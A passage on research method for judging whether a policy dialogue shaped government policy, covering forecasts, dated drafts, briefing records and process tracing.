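The sceptic does slightly better, but five proposals are too few to support much of a conclusion. Even if the supporter did clearly better, that would not show that the dialogue caused the policy, because a dialogue statement can predict policy without causing it, as a barometer predicts a storm. Forecasts are more useful when they include details that the rival explanation makes unlikely, such as an unusual threshold or which ministry will act first because a participant briefed it.

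### Dated drafts and briefing notes

Starting at their next meeting, organisers could save each dated draft of the statement, note who suggested each change, and record which officials they briefed and what those officials already knew. If an official suggested a proposal that entered the statement, these records would reveal the reverse causation. If organisers worry that such records would discourage frank conversation, they could seal them for some years or let an independent researcher read them in confidence.

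The ministry's drafts would be more valuable but much harder to get. If a proposal first appears in the draft written the week after a briefing, the briefing is a likely source, unless a new AI model also caused alarm that week. In *process tracing*, researchers follow a single decision step by step and look for the evidence each explanation should have left, such as a drafter's note giving the reason for a change. This complements comparisons between many proposals or governments, which can show how often dialogues make a difference but not whether a particular dialogue did.
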